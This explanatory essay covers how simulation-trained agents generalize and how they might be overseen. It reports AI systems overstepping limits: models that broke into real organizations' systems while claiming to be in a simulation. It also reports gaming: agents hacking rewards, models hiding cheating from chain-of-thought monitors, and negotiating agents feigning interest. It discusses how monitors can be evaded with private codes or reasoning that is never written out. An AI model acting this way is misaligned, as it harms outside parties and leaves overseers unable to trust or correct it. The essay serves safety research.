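A policy adapts to the simulator it trains in, including its inaccuracies. If a simulated Rubik's Cube always has the same friction, the network can learn a single push that turns one face by exactly 90 degrees. On a stiffer real cube, the same push doesn't turn the face far enough. Domain randomization varies the friction, and anything else the simulator might have wrong, from one episode to the next. No fixed push then works every time, so the agent earns more reward if it tracks how the cube is moving and adjusts.

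*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used this method to train a human-like robot hand. The policy learned entirely in simulation, over the equivalent of about 13,000 years. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to move the fingers.

Training began with one simulated setup based on measurements of the real hand. The program then repeatedly set one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. The program widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 meters per second squared (it is 9.8 on Earth), and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimeters.

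The researchers measured the benefit on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to up to 50 requested positions in a row without dropping it.

| How the simulator varied | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

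The first policy did nearly as well as the last in simulation but almost always failed early on the robot, so simulated scores alone are weak evidence of how well a policy will transfer.

The Rubik's Cube was much harder. A full test required 43 correct moves in a row, and the best policy managed this in two of ten attempts and got at least halfway in six. Sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces in these attempts. When cameras measured the angles instead, the hand never completed the test.

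Randomizing the simulator's appearance also improved transfer. A separate network estimated the cube's orientation from camera images. Without randomization, its error was about 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. With randomization, its error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in reality.

The policy's weights stayed fixed after training, but it used its memory to adapt. Over the course of a run in simulation, it became about 1.6 seconds faster at flipping the cube. When the researchers disabled a random joint partway through, it failed more often at first and then partly recovered. The real hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove, although the training had not included one.

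### Learned simulators

Programmers coded the hand's simulator themselves, but nobody could do that for an entire city. A learned simulator, or world model, is trained largely on video and generates what an agent would see after each action. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a DeepMind model that turns a text description into a world that people or agents can explore in real time. DeepMind tested it by having its agent, SIMA, pursue goals in these worlds. The worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, agents could perform only a limited range of actions, and interactions between several agents remained an unsolved problem. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with sound, advanced physics and natural human motion.

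*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that used a learned simulator for the reinforcement learning itself. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict recorded video of the game Minecraft, then to imitate the recorded play and predict rewards. Finally, it practiced inside its own predictions, with a penalty for departing from the behavior it had imitated. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recordings, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The earlier version of Dreamer in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) needed no human data, but it practiced in the game itself.

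One reason Hafner and colleagues give for training agents in a learned simulator is that letting a half-trained robot experiment in the real world is often unsafe. But mistakes in a learned simulator are harder to find than those in a hand-written one, because it stores facts such as the amount of friction in its weights, where an engineer can't simply look them up. Agents may exploit these mistakes, as they did the bugs in hand-written simulators.

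Computing rewards is another difficulty. XLand's program kept a record of every object, so it could check whether an agent was holding a purple sphere. Genie 3 generates images and has no information about the agent's goal. Designers would probably need another learned model to determine from the images whether the agent had succeeded, and that model could also be wrong.

### Skills can transfer without the goal

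In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right. The only reward was 10 points for collecting it. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

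This is goal misgeneralization. The reward function was correct, and the agents kept their skills, but going right had earned as much reward in training as getting the coin. The levels varied widely in other ways, which made the agents skillful but didn't teach them that the reward was for getting the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped further. But in a maze game, an agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner. When the cheese was instead placed randomly within an area around the corner during training, the agent still used location as a guide unless the area was quite large.

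The CoinRun agent's policy and value function had learned different wrong goals, so inspecting the value function would not have revealed what the agent would do. The value function rated positions next to the end wall highest, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that didn't correct its behavior even though it had the information to do so. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed this partner too, was penalized repeatedly, and did far worse than a random policy.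 It received its past rewards as an input, but it had never needed to use them to check a partner, because no partner in training had been wrong.

This failure appeared in an agent built for another purpose. Shah and colleagues designed many of their other examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and they acknowledge that such examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Better simulators would not necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a faulty idea of what is rewarding, a more accurate world model can make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

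### Goals that refer to something missing

The coin still existed after the researchers moved it. But a simulator contains things that have no counterpart in the real world, such as a score, and an agent's goal may depend on one of them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies a closely related problem, in which an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the new model is quantum mechanical and doesn't contain atoms as distinct objects, the agent can no longer use its old definition to judge its plans.

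His solution is to translate the goal. For each state s in the new model, the agent estimates the probability φ(s′ | s) that it corresponds to a state s′ in the old one. The value of the new state is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) · U_old(s′)

where the sum runs over the old states. To find φ, his program also looks for a second map, from the old model to the new. It chooses the two maps so that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible, both in how actions change the state and in what the agent would see.

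In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map the program found matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. So the right-hand end is still worth 1 and every other position 0. If the goal had been the second position from the left, the same map would have made the new second position worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

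The translation works well here because the two corridors are so similar. As de Blanc says, the method is ad hoc and requires too much computation for large models. A trained network may not have a separate goal that anyone could translate this way. But it might do something similar by accident, and respond to whatever in the real world looks or behaves most like what it valued in training.

An agent that learned to run simulated warehouses with a score on the screen might come to value a high score. A real warehouse has no such score. The agent might then value whatever used to raise it, such as delivered orders, which is close to what the designers wanted. Or it might value the nearest equivalent, a number on a screen that rises when the work goes well, such as a sales figure on a dashboard or a bank balance. Editing a dashboard can be easier than delivering orders, so an agent with this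 goal would again have a reason to tamper. If nothing resembles the score closely enough, the agent might fall back on trained habits.

A missing object tag could be more dangerous. In the simulator, people are tagged as people, so the code can subtract reward whenever the agent hits one. Real people have no tag, so the agent has to rely on features that correlated with the tag in training. It could miss someone lying under a blanket if it learned to look for upright shapes, or someone unconscious if it learned to look for things that move by themselves.

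Langosco and colleagues tested a simple choice of this kind. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. Following either color or shape would have earned the reward in training, so the agent's choice depended on which was easier for the network to learn.

What an agent learns about the end of an episode could also transfer in several ways. Nothing that happens after an episode ends affects the return, so the agent may learn to ignore the later effects of its actions, and leave a machine running or a debt unpaid. It might also treat being switched off like the end of an episode, and its attitude to shutdown could then depend on how its training episodes ended. CoinRun levels ended when the agent reached the coin, so an agent trained that way might seek shutdown. An agent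 trained like the robot hand, whose episodes ended with a penalty if it dropped the cube, might try to avoid it.

An agent may also behave oddly when it runs for longer than its training episodes. In a small world built by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and used shields to protect itself from monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. When they let it run for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on longer episodes.

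Designers can prevent some of these problems by hiding scores from the AI and varying how episodes end. They can't remove every artificial feature, because they need some way to calculate the reward.

### Habits that a simulator doesn't punish

An agent can also do harm outside the simulator with the right goal, if it learned habits that were harmless inside. Reckless exploration is one. Suppose an agent gets five tries at a task and can earn 1 point per try with a method it knows. It also sees an unfamiliar machine, which has a 20% chance of producing 3 points per try and an 80% chance of wrecking the room. If the room resets after each try, testing the machine on the first try brings an average of

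0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 points

compared with 5 for the known method. If the room stays wrecked, the gamble brings only 3. AdA trained on tasks that reset between trials, and this sort of training rewards an agent for trying the machine.

Resets also make an agent indifferent to irreversible loss. If it burns down a simulated forest ten steps before the end of an episode, it loses at most ten steps' worth of whatever the forest provided, and the next episode begins with a new forest. Designers could make losses permanent by running one long episode, but then a single early mistake could spoil the rest of the training. They could instead penalize permanent damage, but they would have to specify in advance what counts as damage.

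A more capable agent might also work out that its worlds are simulations. It would be right throughout training, and nothing would reward it for recognizing the real world. After a million simulated episodes, it might reasonably put the odds at a million to one in favor of the next one being simulated. Even if it noticed six independent clues, each ten times as likely in the real world as in a simulation, it would reach even odds between the two.

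### Language models that took the internet for a simulation

Some language models have already disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computer. They were told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

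In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its login credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described all this as part of a simulation. It mistook the security scanners that installed its package for scripted actors in the exercise.

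The model could recognize the evidence outside the incident. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) had attributed the attacks mainly to a mistaken belief that the internet was simulated. The later assessment found that explanation too generous. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might be real but took the same actions about as often. When told explicitly that it had reached a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 did not upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked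 for a simulated alternative. The model therefore seems to have used the belief partly as an excuse to finish the task.

In one of the other incidents, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated organization's system. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of Anthropic's replays of that moment. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and assumed that it had permission. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but it treated other people's machines as part of the exercise.

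Anthropic found no definite cause, but suggests that models may lean toward concluding that they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that it was in a simulation, which was true during training. These excuses became less common as training went on, so training probably did not reward them consistently.

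A simulation-trained agent would be even less able to tell the real world from a simulation, because it would know only simulators, whereas Mythos 5 had learned from text what real websites and companies look like. The agent might never form the idea of a simulation. It then couldn't excuse careless actions by claiming they were simulated, but it would still have careless habits.

A more dependable remedy is to reward careful behavior in simulation, whatever the agent believes about the simulator. Anthropic found some evidence for this when it took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with more environments designed to teach respect for limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic released.

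### Whether variety and further learning would correct the errors

Optimists can reply that these failures come from too little variety in training, and that developers can add more. If training varies the physics, the partners, the goals and the ways episodes end, the real world may be one more variation. Shah and colleagues confirmed that varied training prevents the CoinRun failure. In their world of apples and monsters, lengthening training episodes from 25 steps to 100 was enough to prevent the failure there.

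The agent could also keep learning after deployment, as Sutton proposes. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, reports that an agent continued to learn in levels where the coin had moved. It learned to pursue the coin without receiving any reward information there.

Varying the training conditions works best against errors that designers can anticipate. Langosco and colleagues knew what to vary because they had fixed the coin's position themselves. Shah and colleagues point out that many conditions stay constant throughout any training, such as the absence of a major world war, and that designers are unlikely to think of them all. The robot hand's ability to adapt is limited evidence about goals, because it adapted to friction and broken joints, which are problems of skill. The agent with the bad partner had a memory and could see its penalties, but it still didn't change its goal.

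Another problem with learning after deployment is that an agent learns from a mistake only after making it. Shah and colleagues built a world in which an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent learned as it worked, and the world never reset. At first it was so clumsy that the forest stayed nearly full. As it got better, it earned more reward, and all its experience reinforced chopping faster. In most copies of the world it then cut down every tree, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. When the researchers changed the world so that an empty forest could never grow back, the agent wiped out the trees permanently.

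Developers could start the agent on work in which mistakes are easy to repair, use safe exploration methods to limit the damage, and give it more freedom as it proves reliable. But they would need a better test of reliability than the agent's reward, which in the forest was at its highest yet just before the trees ran out.

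## Setting goals for and correcting an agent without human language

A user can ask a language-model agent to "tidy this room without breaking anything." The request leaves open where the cups go, whether a half-finished jigsaw counts as mess, and whether a scratch counts as breaking. The agent fills in most of this from the text it was trained on, and the user can correct it halfway through by saying "leave the jigsaw." An agent trained in simulation without human text understands neither sentence, so its overseers need other ways to tell it what they want and to find out what it is planning.

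### Five ways to describe a task

Reward code is the most exact way to set a goal. A designer might give the agent 1 point for each object it puts in the right place and take away 10 for each object it breaks. The agent then gains by breaking an object whenever that lets it put away more than 10 others, whether or not the designer intended this. If rushing lets it put away 15 more objects but breaks one vase, it comes out 5 points ahead. Raising the penalty to 1,000 causes the opposite problem. If the agent has a 0.5% chance of breaking anything it picks up, it gains 1 point per object but loses an expected 5, so it does best by touching nothing. The designer also has to define the right places and what counts as a break. Outside a simulator, the code has to rely on sensors, and a camera may miss a crack on the far side of a vase.

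A formal goal description, like the goals XLand's agents received as input, lets the user change the task without retraining the agent. The user can easily express "every cup on the shelf, every book in the bookcase, nothing broken" if the agent's goal language has terms for all of these, but can't mention a jigsaw if it has no term for one. XLand's formula also makes goals all-or-nothing, so an agent that has put away 19 of 20 objects earns no more reward than one that has done nothing. If the designer accepts 19 objects as an alternative, the agent has no reason to put away the last one. If a vase broke before the agent arrived, "nothing broken" is impossible, so the agent earns no reward whatever it does.

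A demonstration can convey things that nobody would think to write down. Someone who tidies a room on camera might step around a jigsaw and carry a vase in both hands. But the video doesn't show whether they used both hands because the vase was fragile, heavy or wet. A robot that infers the wrong reason might take great care with a heavy plastic jug and none with a wine glass. A good demonstration also contains no accidents, so it doesn't show what to do after one. And people can't easily demonstrate a task for a robot whose body is very different from theirs, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out.

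Demonstrations from several people may also conflict. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of people playing a team video game. Players leave their starting island by one of three launch pads, and the researchers wanted an agent that always used the same one. The network used all three because the players had. Further training on 300 selected demonstrations, 100 for each pad, raised the share of attempts that reached any pad from 56% to 89%, but couldn't teach the agent which pad the researchers preferred. They could have used demonstrations of only one pad, but they wanted to study tasks for which clean examples are scarce. An agent learning from a household where one person keeps shoes by the door and another keeps them in a closet would have the same problem.

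In a comparison, a person watches two clips of the agent and picks the better one. This lets people express a trade-off without putting a number on it, for example by choosing a slow clip in which the vase survives over a fast one in which it breaks. But the agent may also have stayed off the rug in the slow clip, and the choice doesn't show which difference mattered.

The last method is an approval signal, a score for what the agent has just done. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an early system, TAMER, which learned to predict the scores people gave its actions and used the predictions to choose what to do. A user could press "good" when the agent shelves a book and "bad" when it shakes the vase. This is quick, but the agent has to guess which recent action the user meant, and users can only judge what they notice. Someone who sees a clear floor may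 press "good" even if the agent pushed everything under the bed.

Most of these methods are slow to correct an agent that is already working, although a new formal goal can take effect at once. New reward code, comparisons and approval mostly work by changing the agent's weights over many attempts, unless the agent has learned to adapt to feedback as it acts, as AdA did. If a user wants the jigsaw left alone, the agent might take apart several jigsaws before it learns not to.

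### Learning a reward function from comparisons

An agent that learns from scratch needs far more feedback than any person could give. Christiano and colleagues solved this by training a second network, called a reward model, to predict which clips of the agent's behavior people would choose. The agent learned from the reward model, which can score millions of steps without anyone watching.

The reward model assigns a reward to each step. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

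P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

For totals of 3 and 1, this gives an 88% chance that the person picks the first clip. If they pick the second, training lowers the rewards the model predicts for the first clip and raises those for the second. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the 88% to about 84% and limits how much a careless answer distorts the model.

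The agent practiced while people were still making comparisons. The program kept several copies of the reward model and showed people pairs of clips on which the copies' predictions differed. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people usually answered within five seconds. In eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers were enough for the agents to do nearly as well as those trained on the real reward. Atari games took thousands of answers, and the results were more mixed.

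The method's best-known success was teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person spent less than an hour making 900 comparisons, while the robot practiced for the equivalent of about 70 hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

These agents started from random behavior and never received an instruction in words, so the method works without language. But a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so 900 choices carry at most about as much as 110 characters of text. That is too little to teach the agent what a vase is. The choices can mainly show which of the things the network already distinguishes, or can easily learn to distinguish, matter to the user.

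Jelley and colleagues found some evidence for this. They built one set of reward models on the network that had learned to imitate players, and another on a random encoding of the images. The first set predicted preferences better at every amount of data and reached 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons. A program set to prefer one pad made the comparisons, so people might need to make more. A simulation-trained agent's own network could help in the same way, provided it already distinguishes a cracked vase from a whole one.

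Learned reward models can also fail, as hand-written ones do. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The comparisons covered only the agents' unskilled early play, so the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so they repeated the same volley endlessly.

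Another failure arose because people had a limited view of the scene. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, but someone had to notice the problem first. If a tidying robot hid a broken vase behind the sofa, people who saw only the front of the room would reward it for a tidy room.

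The method became far more important for language models than for the agents it was designed for. According to Lambert, researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and it later helped turn them into assistants such as ChatGPT. It is now one of several training stages that come after a model has learned from text. It mostly shapes style and hard-to-define preferences, while companies increasingly use reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers to improve models at mathematics and programming.

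Robotics researchers have also returned to comparisons. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained *Robometer*, a general reward model, on more than a million recordings of robots and people. Earlier models of this kind learned only from labels of how far along the task was. These labels are easy to produce for a successful attempt, where progress can rise from 0 to 1, but harder for a failed one, which may advance and fall back several times. Robometer also learns to predict which of two recordings shows the task done better. Nobody has to label these pairs by hand, because the program can pair a success with a failure or play part of a successful recording backward. Robots trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

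However, Robometer starts from a network pretrained on images and text, and it receives the task as a written instruction. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well comparisons would work for an agent with no human prior. Direct evidence for such agents still comes mostly from simple games and simulated robots, where people could judge nearly everything that mattered within two seconds.

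### A reward function that adapts to the user

Silver and Sutton want future agents to learn from measurable consequences, but someone has to choose what to measure. They suggest letting the reward function learn this from the user. In their sketch, the reward function is a neural network that receives signals from the environment and from the agent's interactions with the user, and outputs a reward. At the lower level of learning, the agent learns to maximize the current reward function, while at the upper level, the user's feedback changes that function.

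A very simple version for the tidying robot would be

r = w₁ · (objects in place) − w₂ · (crashes heard) − w₃ · (minutes taken)

The robot practices with the current weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. If it breaks a vase and the user reports being unhappy, the upper level increases w₂. The user never has to choose a number, and a single complaint can affect thousands of hours of practice.

Silver and Sutton expect this process to correct many bad reward functions before they do serious harm. For example, if an agent were making too many paperclips, people would show concern and the reward function would change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them. They say that, as with human goals, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment." In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver said "I don't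 want to claim that we have the answers" and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes mainly objects that the upper level may have no safe reward function to choose. He imagines it setting the weights on 100 measurements, such as company profits or the user's body mass index. He argues that any combination would give a powerful agent a reason to do something terrible, so a clever way of choosing the weights wouldn't help. He admits that he may have misunderstood the proposal, which is brief.

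The three-weight formula illustrates his point. A robot rewarded for keeping objects in place can raise its reward by locking the owner out of the room, because people take things off shelves. No choice of weights penalizes this, because none of the three measurements detects it. The designers could add a fourth measurement for whether the owner can get in, but the robot might then let the owner in and glue the cups to the shelf.

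Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that the user's feedback could instead be the agent's single overall reward, with the measurements serving only as a guide. Byrnes replies that the agent could then increase its reward by forcing people to give positive feedback, or by changing them so that they do.

Byrnes argues from examples, so he hasn't shown that every possible reward function is unsafe. A neural network could represent far more than a weighted sum of measurements, and Byrnes thinks that a safe reward function probably exists. But the upper level would still have to find it, and feedback can only distinguish between reward functions that have already led to different behavior. If a safe function and a dangerous one both produce tidy rooms until the robot learns to use locks, the user's feedback before then can't distinguish them.

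The disagreement also depends on whether developers would correct an agent in time. Byrnes agrees that developers can now fix a misbehaving agent by changing its reward function and retraining it, and he expects this to keep working for a while. The paperclip example relies on this also working on an agent that could use up the Earth's resources. But such an agent might try to prevent the correction, like the grid-world agent that avoided its user to keep collecting rocks.

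An adaptable reward function therefore seems a sensible way to train a tidying robot, which can't do much to stop its owner from complaining. It offers much less protection against the superhuman agents that Silver and Sutton want to build.

### What overseers lose without readable reasoning

Overseers want to catch a bad plan before the agent carries it out. Current language models make this easier because they usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second program can read it and flag anything suspicious. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before cheating.

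*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this works. Models tend to think in writing even when they don't need to, and they have to do so on hard enough problems. Most language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word or word fragment. The last layer's results can reach the first layer again only through the text the model writes, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through that text. This doesn't guarantee that people can understand it, but models learn from human writing to use words roughly as people do.

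OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to measure how useful a model's chain of thought is for monitoring it. In some, the researchers planted a hint and checked whether a monitor could tell that the model had used it. In others, the monitor had to predict whether the model was cheating. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers, but did badly on one test of whether a model was merely trying to please its user. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs did little harm to monitorability.

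But two runs can't rule out harm from much more training. Korbak and colleagues point out that earlier language models sometimes drifted away from normal English when rewarded only for their final answers. Training the reasoning directly is also risky, because a model may learn to hide a bad plan instead of dropping it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises developers to avoid, where they can, training chains of thought to "look nice".

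Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, could answer about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes, without writing out any reasoning. The length of the questions that models can answer this way, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled about every year since 2019. If that continued for another five years, models could do tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, still without written reasoning.

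Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that makes their output easier to predict. The program samples several attempts at the same prompt. If z is the reasoning in one attempt and o is the output that followed, the reward is based on

log π(o | z) − log (average of π(o | z′) over all the sampled reasoning z′)

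This score is high when the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after reasoning from other attempts. For example, "I'll put the vase in the cupboard first" would score well if the model then did that, while "I'll be careful" would score badly because it fits almost any action.

They tested this on two models that had learned to hide misbehavior. One wrote programs that passed the visible tests but not the hidden ones. The other worked in customer support and denied that products had defects.

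| Model | Rate of misbehavior | Share of misbehavior the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86% | 1% |
| Coding, after | 27% | 37% |
| Customer support, before | 56% | 40% |
| Customer support, after | 25% | 93% |

The training helped both models, though the monitor still missed most of the coding model's remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues also warn that models' growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning already casts doubt on the future of this kind of monitoring. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, normally writes out its reasoning but can omit information from it when told to.

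A simulation-trained agent has no such text. Its overseers could watch its actions, though this was the much weaker method in OpenAI's tests, or look for plans in its activations, as researchers did with the Sokoban agent. If designers chose a network that carries its memory forward as numbers, even its longest plans would never have to appear in a form that people can read. Silver and Sutton would count this as an advantage, because they think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought and expect agents to discover more efficient ones.

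Designers could require the agent to write down symbols before it acts and reward it for making them informative. But the agent could earn this reward with a private code in which symbol 17 means "hide the vase." Anwar and colleagues discourage private codes by penalizing a model if it changes which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. This penalty helps preserve the meanings that words already have for a language model, but the symbols of an agent trained in simulation have no earlier meanings to preserve.

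### Teaching language late

Developers could train the agent in simulation first and teach it language afterward, as Han and colleagues suggest. It could probably learn to describe its surroundings accurately. The simulator records whether a vase is broken, for example, so developers can automatically reward the agent for answering questions about it truthfully. Such an agent would be much easier to instruct, since a user could simply tell it to leave a jigsaw alone.

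Training the agent to explain its reasons truthfully would be harder. Suppose it avoids a vase only because crashes reduced its reward in training. When someone asks why, it could say "crashes lowered my score" or "I didn't want to damage your things." The simulator has no record of the true answer. If people rate the answers, they will probably prefer the second, and the agent will learn to give it whether or not it is true.

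*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) argues that asking an AI system what it is trying to do is not enough, because people can't tell whether to trust the answer. An agent that can talk still needs an incentive to give true explanations. Even models that learned language first leave things out of their answers. When OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy," monitors learned less from the answers than from the reasoning the models wrote before answering.

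Designers could reward the agent for correctly predicting its own behavior instead of for explaining it. For example, they could ask what it would do if the vase were plastic, then put a plastic vase in the simulator and check. This would give the agent a reason to describe its behavior accurately, at least in situations that the designers can simulate. It could still be wrong or lie about what it would do with an object that no test had included, such as a lock.

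Agents that use symbols only to earn reward can invent languages that don't work like human ones. In a 2017 study, Satwik Kottur and colleagues had one agent answer another's questions about objects that differed in shape, color and style. The agents earned reward if the questioner arrived at the right description. With a large vocabulary, they succeeded by using symbols as code numbers for whole objects, so no symbol meant "red" or "square." They developed something closer to words only when the researchers cut the vocabulary to a few symbols and stopped the answering agent from remembering earlier exchanges. People could decode the result because there were only 64 objects, but it would be far harder to decode the private language of agents that run a factory.

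Training an agent on human language first doesn't ensure that its statements are true, either. Also in 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to imitate people bargaining over books, hats and balls, and then rewarded them for getting good deals. Although nobody had programmed them to deceive, some agents learned to feign interest in an item they didn't want so that they could later concede it. The agents also drifted away from understandable English unless the researchers kept one of the two agents fixed during training. A tidying robot that earned more reward when its owner was satisfied could similarly learn to claim falsely that the vase was already broken.

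Recent game-playing agents don't have to invent or learn a language from scratch. SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in 2025, acts in 3D video games, follows spoken or written instructions and can explain the steps it plans to take. It is built on DeepMind's Gemini model, so its language and much of its common sense come from human data. Its fluency is therefore no evidence that an agent trained in simulation without human text could learn to explain itself.

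Developers might instead attach a pretrained language model to a finished simulation-trained agent as a translator. It could turn "leave the jigsaw" into the agent's goal code, as long as the code can express it. But the translator would be less reliable at explaining the agent's behavior to people, because a model trained on human text has learned the reasons people usually give for what they do. If the agent moved a vase into a cupboard, the translator would probably say that the agent wanted to keep the vase safe, even if the agent had only learned that objects in cupboards no longer count as mess.

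## How far existing reinforcement learning safety methods would scale

Many current AI safety methods assume that the system can read. Researchers have also developed methods for agents that learn only from reward, which the designers of a simulation-trained agent could still use. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from very small worlds, and whether the methods would work on a general agent depends heavily on their assumptions.

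### An early test

In 2017, Leike and colleagues built grid worlds covering eight safety problems, from accepting interruption to exploring without accidents. They trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In one, agents earned reward for every tomato plant that looked watered, and both learned to put a bucket over their heads, which made all the plants look watered. In another, both agents took the shortest route to the goal, even though it pushed a box into a place from which it could not be moved back.

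The reward left out the bucket and the box, but the agents also failed when the reward was complete. They learned to walk past a lake of lava, but when the researchers moved the edge of the lake by one square, some ran straight at the lava. Reaching the goal was worth 50 points, and the agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the changed world.

Researchers have since found methods that pass several of these tests, mostly by working on one problem at a time. But Leike and colleagues had asked for methods that work across many different worlds, and said that an agent tuned to their particular worlds would not count as progress.

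### Limits on accidents

A designer who subtracts points for each broken vase has to guess the right number of points. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer choose an acceptable number of breakages instead. The algorithm counts costs separately from reward and looks for the policy π that

maximizes J_R(π) while keeping J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. One common method subtracts λ · (J_C − d) from the return and adjusts λ during training. Suppose the designer allows one breakage per 1,000 objects. If the robot breaks three, the algorithm raises λ, and if it breaks none, the algorithm lowers λ. Packt Hub quotes OpenAI's summary of the advantage: "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs."

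*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach to safe exploration, which means learning without causing serious accidents. The paper tested this approach in Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated robot environments. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithms of the time easily solved the simplest environments but not the hardest.

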